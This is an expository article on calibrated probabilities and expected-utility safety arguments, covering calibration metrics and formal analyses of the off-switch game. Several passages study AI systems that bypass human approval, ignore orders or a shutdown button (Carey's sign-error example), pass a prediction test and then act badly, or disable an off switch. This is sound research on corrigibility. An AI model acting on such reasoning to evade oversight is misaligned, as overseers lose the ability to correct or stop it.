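# Calibrated probabilities and safety guarantees for AI agents that maximise expected utility

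## What calibration is and what an expected-utility guarantee promises

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that reflects how good the outcome is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the theory ranks actions by this sum. Philosophers and economists developed the theory for human choices, and AI researchers have long used it as their model of a rational machine. Some of these researchers also argue that an agent is safe or beneficial because it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An argument of this form is an expected-utility guarantee.

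An agent that maximises expected utility computes the expectation from its own probabilities. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. If the probabilities are wrong, the action the agent ranks highest may be bad. Researchers disagree about whether calibration has to come before a safety guarantee, whether it is enough for one, and whether cautious design could do without it.

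### The choice rule

An agent that maximises expected utility picks, from the set $A$ of actions open to it, the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, and "arg max" means the action with the largest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 60% and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the rule favours taking the umbrella. But if it rains on only 40% of such days, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the walker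 has picked the worse action by following the rule.

One common defence of maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several limits to this defence, including that many decisions come up only once and that successive trials often depend on one another, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. The average also settles near the value computed from the gamble's real chances, so an agent that uses other probabilities has no assurance that its average will be close to the value it computed.

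### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Write $\hat{p}$ for the stated probability, meaning the probability that a system reports or acts on, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that it states.}$$

If a network is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). This definition applies to a collection of forecasts rather than a single one, and calibration does not show which forecasts will come true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. They also warn that a language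 model gives more than one kind of probability. It can write in its answer that it is 80% sure, and it assigns a probability to each fragment of text as it produces it. Either kind can be well calibrated while the other is not.

The usual way to check calibration is a reliability diagram. The analyst groups forecasts by stated probability, often into ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis against the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. When a system forecasts its own success, a point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence (for example, it stated 90% and succeeded 70% of the time), and a point above indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for an older image classifier with 5 layers and a newer one with 110.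 The older network's results lay roughly along the diagonal. The newer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

A reliability diagram does not show how many forecasts each bin holds, so analysts often print a histogram beside it. The diagram can also change with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams.

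Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{freq}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

The $N$ forecasts are divided into $M$ bins, and bin $m$ holds $n_m$ forecasts with average stated probability $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and observed frequency $\mathrm{freq}_m$. Suppose a system states 90% on half its forecasts and is right on 70% of those, and states 60% on the other half and is right on 60% of those. Its ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned, as the diagram does, and it has other faults as a guide to decisions.

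### Discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

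The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and lower is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$ and is smallest when $p = q$.

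In 1973 Murphy split the score into three terms, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Let the forecaster use the value $v_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, let $f_k$ be the frequency of the event on those occasions, and let $\bar{f}$ be its frequency overall. Then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - v_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{f}(1-\bar{f})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

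The calibration term is zero when every point lies on the diagonal. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a lower value is better. Resolution is large when the event is much more frequent after some stated values than after others. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. Siegert shows that the calibration term equals how much a forecaster would improve by replacing each stated value with the frequency observed for it.

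The table compares three invented forecasters on 100 events, of which 50 happen. Uncertainty is 0.25 for each.

| Forecaster | States | Happened | ECE | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Inflated | 90% for 50 events, 80% for the other 50 | 50 of 50, 0 of 50 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
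| Graded | 80% for 50 events, 20% for the other 50 | 40 of 50, 10 of 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The constant forecaster has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The inflated forecaster has perfect discrimination, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would expect 85 events instead of 50, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. Its fault is easier to repair, though. With enough past results, an analyst could relabel its 90% as 100% and its 80% as 0%, which would reduce its score to zero, whereas no relabelling would improve the constant forecaster's score.

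Real forecasts show the same split. Dimitriadis and colleagues used a version of Murphy's decomposition to score rain forecasts for Niamey from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system they describe as world-leading. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.044 and a calibration error of 0.066, for a Brier score of 0.266. Stating the overall frequency of rain every day would have scored better, at 0.244. A statistical model built only from past data had better calibration and resolution than the Centre's forecasts, and scored 0.206.

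Two confidence signals can have similar reliability diagrams but differ greatly in discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares two signals from one small model, one expressed in words and one internal. On clean images the model was right 99% of the time and both signals were high, so their diagrams looked alike. Yet the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for the confidence expressed in words, no better than guessing, and 0.92 for the internal signal.

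Calibration can also improve without much change in discrimination. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. One group practised alongside a classifier that stated cautious probabilities. When the group later worked without the classifier, its calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041, but its resolution had not clearly improved more than that of the other groups. Its members had mostly learned to give less extreme answers.

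### An agent that follows the rule and loses

Consider an agent that can attempt a task or leave it alone. Success gains 1, failure loses 4, and leaving the task alone is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability of success, then

$$EU(\text{attempt}) = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-4) = 5p - 4$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. The agent states 90%, expects +0.5, and attempts the task. If its real success rate on such tasks is 70%, it gets −0.5 on average. Over 100 tasks it expects to gain 50 and instead loses 50, because 70 successes bring in 70 and 30 failures cost 120. The agent never broke the rule. Each time it chose the action with the highest expected utility by its own probabilities, and it would have done better to leave every task alone.

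How much harm an error does depends on the stakes. Here the gain and loss add up to five, so the gap between expected and actual average utility is five times the error in the probability. If failure lost 99 instead of 4, the task would be worth attempting only above a 99% chance of success. An agent that stated 99.5% when its real success rate was 98.5% would again expect +0.5 and get −0.5 on average, so one percentage point of overconfidence would do as much harm as twenty points do with the original stakes. Some errors don't change the decision. With the original stakes, an agent that states 99% when the real rate is 85% averages 0.25 instead of the 0.95 it expected, but it is still right to attempt the task. Underconfidence can also do harm. An agent that states 70% when the real rate is 90% leaves the task alone and forgoes an average of 0.5 each time.

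Calibration would remove the gap between expected and actual utility. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, proves that a decision maker receives the total utility it expects if, within each set of cases that carry the same utilities, its stated probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. For the agent above, this means that the probabilities it states for the tasks it attempts must add up to the number of those tasks that succeed.

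*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) states two guarantees for a decision maker who acts on perfectly calibrated predictions. The average loss equals the loss the predictions implied ("no surprises"), and no other way of turning the stated probabilities into actions would have done better on average ("no regrets"). Swap regret, a related measure, is how much a decision maker would have gained by consistently replacing each action it took with some other action.

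An agent with both guarantees may still do much worse than a better-informed one. Suppose the agent corrects its estimated chance of success from 90% to 70%. It then skips the tasks and gets 0, which is better than the average of −0.5 it would get by attempting them. But if half of those tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 45%, an agent that could tell them apart would attempt only the easier half and gain 0.75 on average from each. Höltgen likewise notes that stating the base rate of rain every day satisfies the calibration condition, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to the day.

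### What the guarantee rests on

An expected-utility guarantee may rest on coherent choice, accurate probabilities, the right utility function, or all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility theory, divides the theory into matching components: a norm for combining utilities and probabilities, a probability function, and a utility function.

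An agent's choices are coherent if they are free of self-defeating inconsistency. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. Coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. They don't determine which outcomes the agent values or guarantee that its probabilities are accurate. The agent in the task example gave success 90% and failure 10%, which is coherent, but it still lost 50. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee the right utility function either, since an agent could forecast flawlessly while pursuing a harmful goal. The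 discussion from here on is about whether the probabilities are accurate.

That question arises even for guarantees that mainly concern the utility function. Russell, a computer scientist, proposes machines that must pursue human objectives while uncertain what they are, and regards this uncertainty as crucial to AI that is "provably beneficial to humans". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of the idea. A robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. If the human always approves good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. This holds even if the robot misjudges the action, because the human's decision corrects the mistake.

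The result changes if the human sometimes errs, because the robot must then use its probabilities to weigh its own judgement against the human's. The basic model assumes these probabilities are accurate, since it sets the robot's initial belief equal to the distribution that generates the human's utility. Without that assumption, the robot can bypass the human when it should wait. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −4, as in the earlier example, and the human makes the wrong call one time in ten. If $p$ is the probability of +1, waiting is worth $1.3p - 0.4$ and acting at once is worth $5p - 4$, so acting looks better only when $p$ is above about 97%. A robot that puts $p$ at 99% will therefore act without waiting. If the real probability is 70%, it gets −0.5 on average, when waiting would have brought 0.51.

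*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves, for a different version of the problem, that a machine assisting an imperfectly rational human stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility. This condition is necessary, but a machine could meet it with far too little uncertainty.

Accurate probabilities matter just as much for a guardrail, a component that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. With the threshold at 1%, a guardrail lets through every action that it rates at 0.5%. If 3% of those actions actually cause harm, it is letting through actions that its designers meant it to block. A developer who cites such a threshold in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence,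 that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also needs evidence that the guardrail's estimates match the real frequency of harm. Developers publish little about calibration of any kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

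## The view that calibrated probabilities come first

An expected-utility guarantee ensures that an agent's choices are good according to its own probabilities. On the view that calibration comes first, this guarantee is of little value until a developer can show that those probabilities match how often events happen, because an agent can choose coherently and still have inaccurate beliefs. Calibration supplies the accuracy that an expected-utility maximiser needs, and without it one of the best-known safety arguments about such agents can fail.

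### What coherence leaves open

Sure-loss arguments, also known as Dutch book arguments, are about beliefs. Suppose an agent will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns 100 cents if it rains tomorrow, and up to 60 cents for one that returns 100 cents if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at 60 cents each collects 120 cents and pays out 100 whatever the weather. The agent is sure to lose 20 cents because its probabilities for rain and dry weather add up to 120%. If they added up to 100%, the bookmaker could not be sure of a profit.

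Coherence protects an agent from sets of bets that are guaranteed to lose money, but not from bets that lose money on average. Suppose an agent assigns a 90% probability to rain and 10% to dry weather in a place where it rains on 70% of days. It will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, though such tickets return only 70 cents on average. A bookmaker who sells the agent one ticket a day at 90 cents will make about 20 cents a day.

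Exploitation arguments, such as Arbital's about the diner with circular pizza preferences, are about choices. The usual version relies on four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it must still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option (independence). A representation theorem proves that an agent meeting all four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Supporters of the argument add that a trader could exploit an agent that broke a condition, and that developers will train such weaknesses out of advanced AI. They conclude that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

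Every stage of this argument is open to doubt. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates only continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of disaster, however small, which is strange but not a certain loss. Making a system unexploitable is also computationally demanding, since maximising expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world is intractable. Being unexploitable helps only against someone who knows the agent's preferences and can trade on them. Company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences, yet companies in competitive markets continue to be run this way. The conclusion also has little content by itself, because an observer who is free to choose the utility function can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

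The same freedom extends to the probabilities. Suppose an observer watches an agent attempt a task in which success gains 1. The agent may think it has a 90% chance of succeeding and would lose 4 if it failed, or that it has a 70% chance and would lose 2. The attempt has positive expected utility either way (0.5 and 0.1), so the observer cannot tell from the choice what the agent believes, or whether that belief is accurate. Even if someone repaired the rest of the exploitation argument, the agent it describes could still be badly wrong about the world.

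### Why calibrated predictions leave no swap regret

Calibration closes this gap, and a short proof can make the claim exact. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half. A decision maker carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and scores 1 for carrying it on a wet day or leaving it on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is calibrated, the decision maker scores on 80% of days. A decision maker who left the umbrella at home on the 80% days, or carried it on the 20% days, would score on only 20% of those days. Consistently replacing one action with another would therefore not help, so the swap regret is zero.

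For the general case, let $U(a,1)$ be the utility of action $a$ if the event happens and $U(a,0)$ its utility if it does not. If the event happens with frequency $q$, the action's average utility is

$$u(a,q) = q\,U(a,1) + (1-q)\,U(a,0)$$

An agent that trusts a stated probability $v$ takes the action $r(v)$ that makes $u(a,v)$ largest. Its swap regret is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(\sigma(r(\hat p)),\,Y) - U(r(\hat p),\,Y)\,\bigr]$$

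where $\sigma$ is any rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one.

Let $q$ be the frequency of the event among all cases in which the stated probability is $v$. The agent takes $r(v)$ in each of these cases, so its average utility is $u(r(v),q)$. A rule that replaced $r(v)$ with action $b$ would average $u(b,q)$. Calibration means that $q = v$, so the replacement would gain $u(b,v) - u(r(v),v)$, which cannot be positive because $r(v)$ is by definition the best action at $v$. The same holds for every stated value, so no replacement rule gains on average. A rule that changes nothing gains zero, so the swap regret is zero.

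Conversely, if trusting the predictions leaves no swap regret in any decision task, the predictions are calibrated. To see this from a single task, suppose the agent announces a number $a$ and receives $1-(a-Y)^2$. An agent that trusts the prediction announces $v$. If the event happens with frequency $q$ when the prediction is $v$, announcing $q$ instead would gain $(v-q)^2$ on average, so any miscalibration produces regret. The result covers only regret about how the agent used its predictions, so a calibrated forecaster may still know very little.

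The "no surprises" property, which the previous section took from Gopalan and colleagues, follows from the same grouping of cases. They compare the real world with a simulation that draws each outcome at random from the stated probability. An agent's expected-utility calculation is always correct for the simulation. If the predictions are calibrated, each outcome follows a given prediction equally often in the simulation and in the world, so the calculation is correct on average for the world too. A developer could then estimate how much harm an agent would cause by adding up the agent's estimates, which is a natural way to use an expected-utility guarantee.

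An agent can misjudge how well it will do even when correcting its probabilities would not change its decisions. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster that states a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, when the real frequencies are 20% and 80%. An agent that uses these forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella expects to choose correctly on 60% of days but does so on 80%. Correcting the forecasts would not change its choices, because 20% and 40% are both below the threshold for carrying an umbrella, and 60% and 80% are both above it.

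### When calibration is only approximate

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so the result would be of little use if a small error could do unlimited damage. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. On the cases with stated probability $v$ and real frequency $q$, let $a$ be the action the agent takes and $b$ any replacement. The gain from switching splits into three parts:

$$u(b,q)-u(a,q) = \underbrace{[u(b,q)-u(b,v)]}_{\le\,|q-v|} + \underbrace{[u(b,v)-u(a,v)]}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{[u(a,v)-u(a,q)]}_{\le\,|q-v|}$$

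The opening bracket equals $(q-v)$ times the difference between $U(b,1)$ and $U(b,0)$, and that difference cannot exceed 1. The closing bracket has the same limit for the same reason. The middle one cannot be positive, because the agent chose $a$ as its best action at $v$. The gain is therefore at most $2|q-v|$, and averaging over all the stated values gives

$$\mathrm{SR} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

Hu and Wu credit this bound to a 2023 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. The last bracketed term is also the agent's surprise, the amount by which its expected utility exceeds the utility it receives, so the average surprise is at most the ECE.

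The ECE in this bound groups predictions by their exact stated value. Wider bins can hide errors that cancel, as when an agent's 71% and 79% predictions are wrong in opposite directions. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the bound also holds for binned ECE if the agent rounds its predictions to the same bins before acting on them.

Some decision makers' regret comes close to the limit. If a forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain on days when it rains 31% of the time, the error is 0.20. The umbrella carrier takes the umbrella and scores on 31% of those days, but would have scored on 69% by leaving it at home. The regret is 0.38, just under the limit of 0.40. Hu and Wu's forecaster has the same error of 0.20 but causes the umbrella carrier no regret. The limit is a worst case over every decision that someone might base on the forecasts.

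The bound also grows with the stakes. If utilities span a range of $R$ instead of 1, it becomes $2R \times \mathrm{ECE}$. The agent in the earlier task example stated 90% and succeeded 70% of the time, with 1 to gain and 4 to lose, so $R$ is 5 and the bound is 2 per task. Its actual regret is 0.5 per task, the amount it would save by leaving the tasks alone and the sum of the three brackets (0, −0.5 and 1). If failure loses 99 instead, $R$ is 100, and a developer relying on the bound to keep regret below 0.5 would need an ECE under 0.25%, compared with 5% at the original stakes. An ECE that looks excellent on an ordinary benchmark may therefore guarantee little when one possible outcome is a catastrophe.

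Allowing some calibration error also lets a forecaster use that error for its own ends. In *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025), a designer picks forecasts to steer a decision maker who trusts them, while keeping the ECE under a fixed limit. When the designer's payoff depends only on how the decision maker responds, the designer's best forecasts overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and are calibrated in between. The decision maker's regret still stays within the bound, but the designer chooses the errors to its own advantage.

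### Dawid, Foster and Vohra

Hu and Wu trace calibration to a 1982 paper by the statistician Dawid. According to *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023), Dawid also saw calibration over a sequence of forecasts as a way to define the foundations of probability. In the late 1990s, Foster and Vohra linked calibration to decisions by showing that predictions are calibrated exactly when decision makers who trust them have no swap regret. They also showed that if every player in a repeated game acts on calibrated forecasts, play settles into a pattern in which no player would gain by swapping one of its actions for another.

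Foster and Vohra also proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what comes next. In their setting, an adversary decides each day whether it will rain and tries to make the forecasts as badly calibrated as possible. A deterministic forecaster fails, because the adversary can send a dry day whenever the forecast is above 50% and a wet day otherwise, which keeps the ECE at one half or more. The forecaster can avoid this by drawing each forecast at random from a carefully chosen distribution. Even if the adversary knows the distribution, but not the draw, the expected ECE shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ days. Up to a constant factor, it is about 0.1 after a thousand days and 0.01 after a million.

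This strengthens the case for requiring calibration, since a forecaster can achieve it even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But the forecaster has to learn the outcome after every forecast, and the guarantee applies only to the sequence as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a disastrous error on any given day.

Calibration becomes much harder when a forecast covers many quantities. Noarov and colleagues note that the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of quantities. If a forecaster rounds each of $d$ numbers to one of ten levels, it has $10^d$ possible forecasts, and full calibration sets a condition on every one. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) uses Foster and Vohra's link between calibration and swap regret to prove that calibration can take an enormous number of rounds. Calibrated forecasts would produce low swap regret, which earlier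 work had shown can take that many rounds. An agent that faces one known decision can do without full calibration. Noarov and colleagues show that it has no swap regret if its predictions are right on average over the cases in which it takes each action. Full calibration is meant for an agent or developer that does not know in advance which decisions the predictions will support.

### The off-switch game

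The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off, shows what inaccurate beliefs can undo. Let $U_a$ be the utility of the action to the human, which the robot does not know, and let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of that utility. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

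$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

The theorem is that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action exactly when $U_a$ is at least 0. Waiting then yields $U_a$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. In both cases the robot gets at least as much as it would by acting or by switching off, so waiting is at least as good on average. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

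*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example that Russell uses to explain the theorem. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If he asks her first, he expects a 60% chance that she says yes, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance that she says no, with a utility of 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

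As in the earlier example of a human who sometimes errs, Rob's beliefs become important once Alice's answer can mislead him. Suppose that it does so with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Let $P_+$ be the probability that the hotel is good for her and $G$ her average gain if it is, and let $P_-$ and $L$ be the probability that it is bad and her average loss. Then asking beats booking at once by

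$$P_-\,L\,(1-\varepsilon) \; - \; P_+\,G\,\varepsilon$$

This is the harm prevented when the human correctly says "no", minus the benefit lost when the human says "no" by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human's error rate to differ between good and bad actions. It shows that five numbers then determine what the robot should do: the probability that the action is good, the average utility if it is good and if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. An error in any of these numbers can lead the robot to bypass the human.

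### A robot that should have asked

Neth works through a version in which Rob is more confident and believes that the utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Rob hears every answer correctly. But if a noisy channel swaps "yes" and "no" in 2% of Alice's answers, the harm that asking prevents is 0.1 × 5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and the benefit it forgoes is 0.9 × 45 × 0.02 = 0.81. Asking is now worth 39.68, so Rob books without asking.

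If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice loses nothing on average when Rob books at once. But suppose that over many such bookings the real range is −40 to 60. Booking at once then brings 10 on average, while asking would have brought 17.48, even with the garbling. The table compares Rob's calculation with the real averages.

| | Rob's belief (−10 to 90) | Real range (−40 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | 10 |
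| Ask, no garbled answers | 40.5 | 18 |
| Ask, 2% garbled | 39.68 | 17.48 |
| Asking is better if garbling is below | 1.2% | 31% |

Rob maximises expected utility, his probabilities are coherent, and he is right about the noise in the channel. His error is that he thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel, when she wants it only 60% of the time. With accurate beliefs, he would stop asking her only if nearly a third of her answers were garbled.

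Making Rob listen to Alice before he decides would not help. If he hears "no", he calculates that booking is still worth about 2.8, because he thinks it fairly likely that the channel garbled a "yes". The real average value of booking after a "no" is about −18.5. Greater confidence makes the problem worse. If Rob believed that the range was −1 to 99, about one garbled answer in ten thousand would be enough to stop him asking.

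Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own model, in which a designer sets how uncertain a robot is about the preferences of a population of customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what they want. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct statistical inference from the signal. A more uncertain robot had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful, and the loss in value grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. On this account, designers should aim for accurate uncertainty, since maximising it would make the robot useless.

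### Objections about inaccurate beliefs

Much of Neth's criticism is about the accuracy of the robot's beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers find it very hard to write a reward function that captures human preferences, and a robot that always defers would spare them the task. Neth replies that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and that the right prior would presumably be just as hard to specify.

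Someone who puts calibration first can partly answer this by saying that designers do not have to write down the right prior if they can compare the robot's predictions with results and correct them. If guests liked their hotels only 60% of the time, designers would soon see that Rob's 90% was too high. But such a record is hard to obtain. Neth notes that people sometimes lie about their preferences, even to themselves, so the answers used to correct the robot may be misleading too.

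*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that is harder to find. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's games, an AI system is given how the human's reward depends on a hidden parameter, but not the parameter's value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error. The faulty system then calculates that one action is worth 2 or 54, depending on the parameter, when it is really worth 2 or −50. The safe alternative is worth 1. Both calculated values are above 1, so the faulty system takes the action whatever the human orders. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases and reduces the expected reward by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in any one case, so the expected reward is negative whatever strategy the human uses. Adding a shutdown button doesn't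 help, because the faulty system calculates no benefit from obeying it.

Carey explains that the theorems about deference do not apply here because they assume that the system draws correct conclusions about what the human values. Whether the system's error counts as a failure of calibration depends on which predictions a tester checks. The system's probabilities for the hidden parameter are exactly right, so testing them would not reveal the error. A tester would have to check its predictions about benefit to the human, which is the quantity the guarantee is about. The faulty system is certain that the action beats the alternative, and it is wrong half the time.

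Another of Carey's examples shows how a system can pass a test of its predictions and still act badly. Milli and colleagues proposed that a system should follow human orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and act independently only if the predictions are accurate. Carey imagines a system that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. The human always chooses the good action, and the system's predictions are all correct. Once it is free to act, it performs the bad action every time.

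### Objections that accurate beliefs would not remove

Now suppose that Rob is right and the range really is −10 to 90. With 2% of answers garbled, he still books without asking, and the average result is slightly better than if he had asked. But in one case out of ten Alice does not want the hotel, and she gets no chance to refuse it. Calibration protects her average utility but does not keep her in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Neth is concerned about irreversible actions, such as a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. People may want a veto over such an action even if the AI system's probabilities are excellent.

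A difference in information can also remove the incentive to defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

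| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant bypass the human half the time, even though every probability in the example is correct and the human is perfectly rational.

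Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make deference rarer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar effect when asking and overseeing carry penalties. In its simplest case, an agent that always asks does worse than one that asks only when its own information suggests a problem, because a human who lacks that information will sometimes stop a good proposal.

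The robot may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that an agent's deference depends on its available sources of information as well as its calibration.

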